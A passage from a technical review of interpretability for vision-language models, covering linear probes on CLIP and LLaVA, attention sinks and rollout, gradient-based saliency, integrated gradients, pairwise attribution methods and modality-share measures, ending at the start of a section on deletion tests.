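Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, had CLIP choose between the correct and the swapped caption for computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP chose correctly 58%, 53% and 50% of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained linear probes to identify an attribute of a particular object, such as its colour, from the image vector alone or the text vector alone. On combinations of attribute and object that were absent from the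 probes' training data, the image probes scored between 95% and 99%, and the text probes 99% or 100%.

The paper's random baseline is 12% for two of the datasets, because the probe has eight attributes to choose from. This baseline is too low, since a vector that only lists the two colours in a scene would let a probe guess between them and be right half the time. As a stricter check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained CLIP's encoders from scratch to recognise the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% on images and 85% on text. CLIP's image vectors reached 96% on the same kind of scene, which is strong evidence that they link colours to shapes. The 100% on text is weaker evidence, because probes on the retrained encoders already scored 85%.

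To find out why matching fails, they left both encoders unchanged and trained a matrix A to transform the text vectors, changing the score from u · t to u · (At). They used the swapped captions as wrong answers in training. Accuracy on new scenes rose to 95%, 97% and 94%. A matrix applied to finished vectors cannot add information about the scene, so the links must already have been there, but along different directions in the image and text vectors. The cosine similarities between the image and text probes' weights were only 0.09 to 0.20 before A transformed the text, and 0.65 to 0.78 afterwards.

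In the notation above, the difference t₁ − t₂ between a caption and its swapped version pointed away from the directions in which image vectors record which shape has which colour. Koishigarina and colleagues think CLIP's training never required these directions to line up, since a model can match most images and captions by what each contains. The matrix helped less on real photographs. It raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on a benchmark of captions with swapped words, and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary single-object classification.

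### From the image encoder to the answer

A generative model has more places to lose information. *Response Wide Shut?* reports linear probes at three of them: the image encoder's output, the connector's output and the language model's output. At each stage the probe received the average of all the vectors. The researchers also put the same task to the model as a multiple-choice question. The tasks were naming common objects, naming dog breeds and bird species, counting one to four objects, and saying whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NEXT, in percent:

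| Task | Probe on image encoder | Probe after connector | Probe on language model's output | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Bird species | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Counting | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Position | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

Guessing gives about 7% on the recognition tasks and 25% on the others. With shuffled labels, the probes scored at most 15.5% on common objects, 6.1% on dog breeds and 25.7% on counting.

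The connector loses little information. For breeds and species, probe accuracy falls inside the language model, and a probe on the model's output cannot recover most of the answers. InstructBLIP, another generative model, fails differently on birds. A probe on its output identifies the species 60.7% of the time, but its written answer is correct only 13.0% of the time, so the model often answers wrongly even though its output still contains the information.

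A larger language model helped only partly. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NEXT named the dog breed correctly 49.4% of the time, while a probe placed after its connector was correct 86.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that the training data caused this gap, since only 0.17% of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds.

On position, the order reverses for LLaVA-1.5. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, while the probe on its image encoder scored 50.2%. The researchers conclude that the encoder captures spatial arrangement poorly, but their own baseline makes this doubtful. The language model scored 25.6% without any picture, so the information that lifted LLaVA-1.5 above chance must have come through the encoder's vectors, and the probe failed to read it. Averaging the patch vectors may blur where things are. The probe also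 received no question, so it couldn't tell which object was meant. A dog above a cat counts as "above" if the question is about the dog and "below" if it is about the cat, so the probe would be right about half the time even if it read the layout perfectly.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, avoided training a probe on most of their tasks. They paired four image encoders with the same language model and trained only the connector, so each encoder's vectors were identical inside and outside the generative model. In one task, a picture has one marked point and a second picture of the same scene has four, and the goal is to find which of the four matches the first. They compared the patch vectors at the marked points and picked the option with the highest cosine similarity. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, this method was 81.9% accurate. The full generative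 model built on DINOv2 scored 17.0%, and 25.1% when it received a blank image. With CLIP, the three figures were 53.2%, 18.1% and 24.5%. The encoder alone also beat the full model on the other five tasks, which included judging depth and matching art styles.

The comparison favours the encoder somewhat. Its readout starts with the positions of the points and a method for comparing them, whereas the generative model has to find the lettered dots and work out from the question what to do with them. To test whether the question's wording was the obstacle, Fu and colleagues trained up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, but accuracy barely changed. They then fine-tuned either the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, adjusting 16.7 million weights in each case. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most. It also stopped the model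 from favouring certain answer letters, a bias that had been nearly the same with and without a picture.

The direct readouts kept working on the visual tokens through most of the language model's layers, although on some tasks their performance fell sharply in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found a similar pattern on tasks that require outlining objects. The visual tokens became more informative over the first two-thirds of the layers, then sharply less informative. A probe on the output, like the one in *Response Wide Shut?*, comes after that drop, so it can't show how much information was available in the middle layers.

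### Strengthening what the model underuses

The gap persists in 2026 models. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven vision-language models which of two objects is closer to the camera. Closer objects usually look larger and appear lower in a photograph, so the researchers rendered scenes in which these cues pointed to the wrong object. When the closer object appeared higher, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 42.8% of the time, worse than guessing.

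They averaged the visual tokens of each object into vectors c_A and c_B and trained a linear probe on the difference c_A − c_B. In the probe's training scenes, depth was unrelated to either cue. On the scenes that misled the model, the probe's direction gave the right order 99.0% of the time. This fell to 63% when a grey image replaced the scene, so most of the probe's accuracy depended on the picture.

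Instead of erasing this direction, Zou and Marttinen strengthened it. If v is the direction, with length 1, they computed z = v · (c_A − c_B), whose sign says which object the readout puts closer. They then moved the two objects' tokens apart along v:

$$h_A \to h_A + \alpha\, m\, \mathrm{sign}(z)\, v, \qquad h_B \to h_B - \alpha\, m\, \mathrm{sign}(z)\, v$$

Here m is the average length of the token vectors and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit uses only the order already readable from the tokens, not the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, and from 50.2% to 90.8% on scenes in which the closer object looked smaller. Random directions left both accuracies near their starting points (41.5% and 51.6%). Adding v at the position where the model produces its answer, rather than at the two objects, gave only 47.6% and 51.0%.

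This is better evidence than a probe score, because changing the direction changed the answers in the expected way and changing other directions didn't. But it is evidence of what the model can respond to, which may differ from what it relied on before the edit. In the rendered scenes, Qwen's answers barely varied with the depth readout before the edit. On real photographs they already followed it, and the edit gained only 5.6 points when height was misleading and 1.4 points when size was.

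The edit's effect also depends on the model. It raised Gemma-4-12B's score on the rendered scenes with misleading height only from 34.0% to 37.6%, although a probe could read depth almost perfectly from the model's later layers. On real photographs, it made both Gemma models worse.

### When the probe finds nothing

Two studies from 2026 report negative probe results that the models' behaviour supports. *A failure of Imagination* followed up the probes that counted shapes from drawing code with one that does not depend on counting. It trained linear maps to match the hidden states for a piece of code with DINOv2's vector for the picture the code draws, and measured how often the correct pairs were matched. Vision-trained models again did about as well as text-only ones, both on this test and on COCO photographs and their captions.

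*A failure of Imagination* also compares the models' answers. Given the code, Qwen-2.5-VL and Pixtral counted the shapes no better than the text-only models, though both did far better when given the picture. The probes averaged hidden states over the whole program, so they might have missed visual structure held in a few tokens, but the comparison of answers doesn't depend on them. The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-VL to produce from the code the internal vectors it computes from the picture, without giving it the correct counts, and its counts from code improved substantially. The language model can therefore represent useful visual structure when given text, but ordinary training on questions about pictures had not taught it to do so.

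*Cosine Misleads* studies models that generate a few "visual thought" vectors after looking at a picture and before answering. Training pushes these vectors towards the embedding of the relevant part of the picture, on the assumption that a closer match helps the answer. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way and tested them on V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered scenes. Versions whose vectors matched more closely tended to be less accurate.

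*Cosine Misleads* trained linear probes to predict the correct answer letter from the last visual-thought vector and from the position where the model writes its answer. The probes scored between 48.7% and 69.1% at the answer position, and between 32.5% and 41.9% on the thought vector. By the paper's counts, A is the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so always choosing A would score 37%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The thought vectors therefore held almost no information about the answer that a linear probe could find.

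A thought vector that doesn't contain the answer could still affect it, for example by marking where in the picture to look, so the researchers also corrupted the vectors. They set them to zero, added noise, or swapped in those from another question. No corruption changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points (eight questions), and for the version with the largest change, every corruption improved accuracy. Yet accuracy differed by up to 14.6 points across the five versions. The extra training was meant to improve the vectors, but because they had so little effect on the answers, the researchers attribute these differences to the training's effect on the language model's shared weights.

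## How do attention and gradients turn a match score into a map of pixels and words?

Erasing or strengthening a direction can show that a model uses a property in general, but the researcher with the saliency map wants to explain a single score. CLIP scored one photograph 0.31 against the caption "a dog running on a beach", and he wants to divide that score among the photograph's patches and the caption's words. Most methods for doing this rely on attention weights, gradients or both.

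### What an attention weight measures

Most CLIP encoders are transformers, and so are the language models inside LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text, and updates one vector per token, layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then receives

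$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the number of entries in a key. The number α_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. A layer runs several of these steps in parallel, called attention heads, and adds their outputs to the vector that token i already had.

Token i receives the vector α_ij v_j from token j, so the size of that contribution depends on the length of v_j as well as on the attention weight α_ij. A weight of 0.4 on a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 6 contributes one of length 0.6. People often colour the weights over the picture as an explanation, because for each i they are positive and add up to 1 and so look like shares of the output, but this leaves out the length of v_j.

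*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic mismatch of this kind in generative vision-language models. When LLaVA-1.5 processes the word "knife" or "cup", it gives high attention weights to the relevant patches, but also to a few irrelevant ones, which are the same for both words. The paper calls these irrelevant patches visual attention sinks. Most lie in the background. Their vectors have extreme values in one or two fixed entries (1415 and 2533 in the 7-billion-parameter model), and the token that marks the beginning of every text has extreme values in the same entries.

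The researchers then blocked the text tokens from receiving anything from the sink patches. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random patches lowered it a lot. They also measured the length of α_ij v_j directly and found that it was much smaller for sinks than for other patches. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that this is because the sinks' value vectors are small. When the paper removed the visual sinks from one example before the first layer, about 95% of their attention weight moved to sink tokens in the text.

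The weight on a sink is still meaningful. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read can put its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' weight to the other patches. In heads that focus on the image, this improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, from 50.0 to 53.7. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. High attention to a sink patch therefore reflects how the head works and is a poor guide to which part of the picture informed the answer.

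### Following attention through the layers

One attention map covers one head in one layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which combines all the layers. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes, the calculation is

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

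Here Ā is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and L is the number of layers. The identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged. CLIP's image encoder adds a class token, whose final vector becomes the image embedding. The class token's row of R holds one number per patch, and these numbers form the map.

Rollout assumes that tokens mix in proportion to their attention weights, an assumption that *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states explicitly. It also assumes that half of every vector survives each layer. The formula leaves out value vectors, so attention sinks distort the scores. Suppose the class token in a one-layer network gives 0.8 of its attention to a patch of sand that acts as a sink, 0.15 to the dog and 0.05 to itself. Rollout gives the sand 0.4 and the dog 0.075, even if the sand's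 value vector is zero. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the hidden states change.

A bigger problem is that rollout can't explain why CLIP scores one caption higher than another. The image encoder never receives the caption, so its attention weights, and therefore the rollout map, are the same for "a dog running on a beach" and "a bowl of soup".

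### Bringing in the caption with gradients

Gradients make a map depend on the caption. The gradient of the score with respect to a number inside the network tells how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly and everything else followed from it. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each location i in a coarse grid has a value F_ic for every channel c. A channel is a pattern detector that the network applies at all locations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score S over the n locations to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels at each location:

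$$w_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_{ic}}, \qquad H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c F_{ic}\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map shows only locations that push the score up. The method assumes that a channel should have the same weight everywhere in the image, and that the score changes in proportion to the channels' activations all the way from zero to their actual values. It also assumes that each location in the layer still corresponds to the same place in the image.

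Grad-CAM doesn't suit transformer versions of CLIP well. The image embedding comes from the class token alone, so the patch vectors in the last layer have no influence on the score and their gradients are zero. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to apply Grad-CAM to the second-to-last layer instead, and the maps highlighted spots unrelated to the caption.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) presents a method for transformers that later papers call GAME, or CheferCAM after Hila Chefer. It has the structure of rollout but multiplies every attention weight by its gradient. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, write the map as the class token's row of

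$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla_{A_{\ell,h}} S \odot A_{\ell,h}\big)^{+}\Big)$$

where A_{ℓ,h} is the attention table of head h in layer ℓ, H is the number of heads, ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. One starts with the identity matrix, because at first each token contains only itself, and multiplies in one layer after another.

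The gradient makes the map depend on the caption and also corrects for sinks. Since o_i is the sum of α_ij v_j, the gradient of the score with respect to α_ij equals (∂S/∂o_i) · v_j. A sink with a tiny value vector gets a tiny gradient, so multiplying its attention weight by the gradient removes most of its undeserved credit. However, the method keeps only positive products, so evidence against the caption is lost in each head before the average. It also follows only the attention steps and skips the small networks that transform each token's vector between them. Zhao and colleagues found the method's maps confusing on CLIP and attributed this to the attention weights, which concentrate on very few patches in some layers.

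### Integrated gradients

The gradients so far describe only tiny changes near the actual input, so they can be misleading when a score has levelled off. For example, the score min(x, 1) has zero gradient at x = 2 because small changes to x have no effect, yet the score would fall from 1 to 0 if x dropped to 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) solves this with integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input x′ that should carry no information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x. Each feature's credit is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

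$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + s\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

This result illustrates completeness, the property that the credits of all the features add up to S(x) − S(x′). If the photograph scores 0.31 and a black image scores 0.05 with the same caption, the pixel credits add up to 0.26. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives the size and sign of a credit a meaning. A credit of −0.02 is a loss of 0.02 relative to the baseline. Grad-CAM's values have no such unit. Integrated gradients also gives the same credits for any two networks that compute the same function, a property that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness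 of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists as one of the method's two founding requirements. The attention-based methods lack this property because two networks could compute the same score with different attention weights.

Completeness guarantees the sum of the credits, but how that sum is split among the inputs depends on the baseline and the path. A black baseline gives black pixels no credit, because x_i − x′_i is zero for them, so a black dog could be missing from the map. The half-faded images along the path are also unlike the photographs the model trained on. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to the baseline and noisy credits among the method's weaknesses.

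### Grad-ECLIP, a method built for CLIP

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP around the way CLIP's image embedding arises. The embedding is a projection of the class token's final vector, and that vector is approximately the sum of what the class token received from attention in each layer. They keep the last layer's output, o_cls, and approximate the score by a weighted sum of its entries, w · o_cls. The weights that match the score's own gradient are w_c = ∂S/∂o_cls[c]. Because o_cls is itself a sum over patches, the approximate score splits into one term per patch:

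$$S \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}, \qquad H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here v_ic is entry c of patch i's value vector and λ_i is the attention weight from the class token to that patch.

Zhao and colleagues then change λ_i. Because the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches, they replace the softmax weights with the raw query-key products, rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. For example, if three patches have products of 10, 8 and 2, their softmax weights are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, and their rescaled weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The maps become fuller and easier to read. But the second patch now gets three-quarters of the weight of the first, although CLIP gave it about a seventh, so the values no longer add up to an approximation of the score.

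The method treats the projection as linear and assumes that the last layer is enough to explain the match score. It is therefore unsuited to models such as ALBEF, which mix image and text in further layers after the encoders. It works the same way on captions, with the end-of-sentence token replacing the class token, except that it sums over the last eight layers instead of using only the last.

The maps change with the wording of the caption. For a photograph of a person in the snow, the map for "holding" covers the hands, and the map for "standing" covers the legs and some upright sticks in the background. For "banana", the map highlights the yellow areas of a normal photograph but the curve of a pencil sketch. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape when both are present. Their evidence is a handful of pictures, so this is still a hypothesis, which could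 be tested with blue bananas, for instance.

### Why a map for "cat" can land on a dog

Bilgiç and colleagues studied maps that highlight a dog when the caption says "cat". They trace the problem to the text vectors. For all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, the cosine similarity between CLIP-style text vectors was above zero, with an average of 0.59. The vector for "cat" therefore contains a good deal of the vector for "dog", plus a remainder at right angles to it:

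$$t_{cat} = \cos\theta\; t_{dog} + t_{rest}$$

If a method's map depends linearly on the text vector, the map for "cat" contains cos θ times the map for "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues call this part the ghost signal. (Linearity holds exactly for the simplest methods. The layer products and zeroed negatives in CheferCAM break it, so for that method the argument is an approximation.)

Orthogonal Semantic Projection removes from the text vector everything it shares with a list of distractor words before computing the map. With "dog" on the list, the vector for "cat" loses its component along "dog", and the dog fades from the map.

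Whether this makes the explanation more faithful depends on which score it is meant to explain. CLIP's score is linear in the text vector too, so a dog photograph's score for "cat" contains the same share of its score for "dog". A map that shows the dog therefore correctly explains why CLIP gives the photograph a fairly high "cat" score. The cleaned map explains the score of an edited caption vector that CLIP never used. It is more useful than the original map for locating cats, but less useful for understanding why CLIP confuses them with dogs.

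### A match depends on pairs

Every method so far gives one number per patch or one number per word. A match score has a structure that such lists can't hold. Suppose the normalised image vector is a sum of contributions from patches, u = u₁ + u₂ + …, and the text vector is a sum of contributions from words, t = t₁ + t₂ + …. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$u \cdot t = \sum_i \sum_j u_i \cdot t_j$$

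so the score is a sum over pairs of a patch and a word. No patch adds anything by itself.

Take two patches, one showing the dog and one showing the beach, and a caption with two words, "dog" and "beach". Here are the pair scores for two imaginary models, with a row for each patch and a column for each word:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

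Both models give a total score of 0.6. Model A matches the dog patch with "dog" and the beach patch with "beach". Model B matches both patches equally with both words, perhaps because dogs and beaches appeared together so often in training that it doesn't distinguish them. A map over the image adds up each row, which gives 0.3 for each patch in both models. A map over the caption adds up each column, which also gives 0.3 for each word, so the two models have identical maps.

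Deleting one part at a time doesn't distinguish the models either, because removing the dog patch leaves a score of 0.3 in both. Their scores differ only when we remove parts of both inputs. Without the dog patch and the word "beach", the only remaining pair is the beach patch with "dog", which scores 0 in model A and 0.15 in model B.

Agarwal makes this point central to a position paper and urges researchers to stop relying on separate explanations for each modality. In one example, a model receives a recording of a speaker and the transcript, and classifies the statement as negative because of the sarcastic tone. A text map marks the positive words, which suggests a positive classification. Neither a map of the words nor a map of the sound can show that the tone matters because of the words it accompanies.

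With the caption held fixed, CLIP's score is an ordinary function of the image, so integrated gradients can divide it among the pixels. This correctly gives each pixel's total contribution, summed over all the words in the caption. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) is therefore too strict in calling integrated gradients inapplicable to dual encoders.

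### Dividing the score among pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended integrated gradients to pairs. Write the score as f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), with an image encoder g and a text encoder h. They choose two uninformative references, a black image r_a and a row of padding tokens r_b, and start from

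$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Subtracting the middle terms removes whatever the caption scores with a black image and whatever the image scores with an empty caption. The last term puts back what those two subtractions removed twice. What remains depends on both inputs together. Calculus turns this expression into a double integral over a path from r_a to a and a path from r_b to b. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so the double integral splits into a product of two separate ones. The result is a matrix of credits, one for each pair of an image feature i and a text feature j:

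$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big) (b - r_b)_j$$

J^a_ki is the average gradient of entry k of the image embedding with respect to image feature i along the path, and J^b_kj is the corresponding average for the text embedding and text feature j. Moeller and colleagues estimate each average from 50 steps. If each embedding were a plain sum of parts and the references had zero vectors, A_ij would equal u_i · t_j from the two-patch example.

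The A_ij sum to the four-term expression, up to a small numerical error. They sum to the score itself only if the references score close to zero. Users should check this for each model, because CLIP's training doesn't force a black image to have zero similarity with a caption.

Summing the credits over the entries of each token's vector leaves one number for each patch-word pair. The user can pick the word "dog" and view its credits over the picture, or draw a box around the beach and see which words that region supports. With OpenAI's CLIP on COCO photographs, the patch with the most credit for a named object lay inside the human-drawn box around that object in 79.0% of cases. The best of the four other pair-based methods tested reached 54.6%. Agreement with human boxes measures how plausible the credits are, but it can't establish whether they are faithful.

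The signs of the credits contain information that summing a row would obscure. Moeller and colleagues took photographs containing two different objects, both named in the caption. The credit between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the credit between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. CLIP therefore seems to lower the score for mismatches as well as raise it for matches. They also replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible but wrong one. The score fell in 95.2% of the pairs, and so did the credit between the altered word and the object's region.

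Performance varied widely between objects and models. For a CLIP version trained on the LAION dataset, the average share of positive credit that fell inside the correct box was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. About half of the failures the researchers examined were in scenes where certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms or baseball fields. Model B above is an extreme case of this.

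For speed, the researchers compute credits from the second-to-last layer instead of the pixels. At that layer, each patch's vector contains information from other patches, so credit assigned to the dog patch may partly belong to its surroundings.

### Letting tokens play a game

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reach pairs without gradients. They treat tokens as players in a game. A set M of tokens stays visible, a neutral baseline replaces the rest, and the payoff ν(M) is CLIP's score for what remains. Their method, FIxLIP, looks for the simplest formula that predicts the payoff of every set from single tokens and pairs:

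$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The explanation is the set of numbers e that minimizes the average squared error. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. Baniecki and colleagues think Moeller's method ranks tokens badly in their tests because it leaves out pairs within a modality and the effects of single tokens.

FIxLIP weights each set in the average by the probability of drawing it when every token stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. At p = 0.5, about half the picture is usually missing, and CLIP may be scoring images it can't recognise. Raising p to 0.7 gives more weight to sets that look more like real inputs. The resulting e_ij are called weighted Banzhaf interactions in game theory. The better-known Shapley weighting has no adjustable parameter like p.

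Sampling takes little computation with dual encoders. After encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, one can combine them into a million scores using only dot products. This matters because there are many unknowns, with 25,425 pairs in a CLIP model that has 196 patches and 30 text tokens. For larger models, only the most promising tokens are kept, for example the top 72.

A FIxLIP explanation can always be converted to an ordinary map, where token i gets its own effect e_i plus p times the sum of its pair values. If models A and B have no single-token effects, and each token's pair values sum to 0.3, then at p = 0.5 each patch and each word gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in both models. The models differ only in their individual pair values, so the maps are identical.

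Baniecki and colleagues tested how much this matters on collages of four ImageNet pictures with captions naming one to four of the objects. They measured the share of total pair credit with the correct sign, which is positive between a word and its matching picture and negative between a word and the other pictures. A random explanation scores 0.25.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
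|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When a caption names four objects, the single-token methods perform close to random. The test favours pair methods by design, since it requires information that a single map cannot express, but captions with several objects are ordinary. The pair values also expose odd matches. In one photograph, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

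A formula with only pairs of tokens can't represent whether CLIP links "orange" to "square" in a picture, because that involves two words and an image patch. Baniecki and colleagues leave larger groups of tokens to future work.

### How much of the score belongs to each modality?

Sometimes the useful answer is a single percentage. A hospital may want to know whether a model that receives an X-ray and a doctor's notes uses the X-ray at all. *MM-SHAP* (2022) calculates such a share from Shapley values, which come from the same kind of game. Imagine revealing the tokens one at a time in random order and noting how much the score changes each time. A token's Shapley value φ is its average change over all possible orders. The text's share is

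$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\varphi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\varphi_j| + \sum_{i \in \text{image}} |\varphi_i|}$$

and the image's share, V-SHAP, is the rest.

The share doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly. The paper measures it for versions of ALBEF fine-tuned for different tasks. Averaged over a benchmark of captions with altered details, the text share was 62.4% for a version trained to answer questions and 56.0% for one trained to find the object a phrase refers to. The question-answering version rejected every correct caption, so its accuracy would have been little help in judging how much it relied on each input.

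For a dual encoder, however, the measure is almost uninformative. When a score is a sum over patch-word pairs, a pair adds its value once both its patch and its word are present. Each of the two comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the value. In models A and B every patch and every word has a Shapley value of 0.15, and the text share is 50% in both. With other numbers, the signed totals for image and text would still be equal, and the share could differ from 50% only because the formula uses absolute values. Real CLIP models don't fit this description exactly, because masking one patch changes the vectors of the others and an empty input doesn't score exactly zero. Their structure still largely forces a share near 50%. The measure is more informative for models that combine image and text inside one network, where the output can depend on only one of them.

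Shapley values are also expensive. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, replace the game with a simple local model, in the tradition of an older method called LIME. They divide the input into units such as image regions and words, switch random subsets off, and record the score y for each version. They then fit a linear formula that predicts y from the list z of which units were on:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \pi_n\,(y_n - \beta_0 - z_n \cdot \beta)^2 + \lambda(1-\rho)\sum_m \tau_m \|\beta_m\|_2 + \lambda\rho\,\|\beta\|_1$$

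The weight π_n is larger for versions closer to the original input. The middle term pushes all the coefficients β_m of a modality to zero together, and the last term pushes the coefficients of single units to zero. The constants λ, ρ and τ_m set the strength of these two penalties. A modality's share is the total size of its coefficients divided by the total size of all coefficients.

In tests with CLIP on questions about photographs, LEMON used about 2,700 model evaluations per explanation and MM-SHAP used about 96,000, though the difference in time was smaller (7.5 seconds against 9.8). Rankings from repeated runs correlated at 0.68 for LEMON, 0.72 for MM-SHAP and 0.92 for DIME, a slower LIME-based method. For a medical model, the average shares over 24 predictions were 68% for the chest X-ray, 26% for the clinical text and 6% for vital signs.

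The linear formula has no terms for pairs, so it can't distinguish model A from model B either. If the group term sets a modality to zero, that doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored it, because the modality's influence may have been too weak to outweigh the penalty.

Amit and colleagues measure information in the model's internal vectors instead of using masking. They split the information about the output into four parts: information only in the text, information only in the image, information in both, and information that emerges only when the two are combined. Each modality's share is its unique information divided by the total unique information. On VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the text share was 53.6% for PaliGemma2, 55.5% for BLIP, 59.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 60.9% for SmolVLM.

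The measure is presented as capturing interactions, but the formula for the shares drops the shared and combined parts. In one of the paper's own test cases, the output is 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone gives any information about the output, so both unique parts are zero and the share is 0 divided by 0. The separate estimate of combined information is the useful number in such a case.

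Agarwal proposes a direct check on any explanation that covers several modalities. Replace modality m with a neutral input, such as a blank image, and measure how much the model's output changes (Δf_m) and how much the explanation for that modality changes (ΔE_m). The requirement is

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\, \Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

for some constants α_m > 0 and β_m ≥ 0. An explanation that hardly reacts when the model's output collapses would fail. The paper also wants the rule to catch the opposite error, a confident heat map on an X-ray that the model ignored. The inequality can't do that. If the model ignored the X-ray, Δf_m is zero, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and any explanation passes. Catching the error would take an upper limit on ΔE_m as well.

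Keeping only the parts of a modality that an explanation highlights should preserve the output, and removing them should change it. Explanations should also be stable, meaning that small changes to one input that leave its meaning intact should barely alter the explanation of any input. Agarwal illustrates a failure of stability with a photograph of a white dog lying next to a bicycle. A slight perturbation left the model's caption unchanged, but "memes" rose above "puppy" and "labrador" in a list of concepts computed with SpLiCE.

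## Do the highlighted regions show what the model relied on?

If CLIP's score of 0.31 for "a dog running on a beach" depends on the dog, covering the dog should lower it, and covering an equal area of sky should make little difference. Most tests of saliency maps are versions of this check. The results are harder to interpret than they look, because covering part of a photograph with a grey patch also makes the image unusual, which could itself change the score.

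### Deletion and insertion tests

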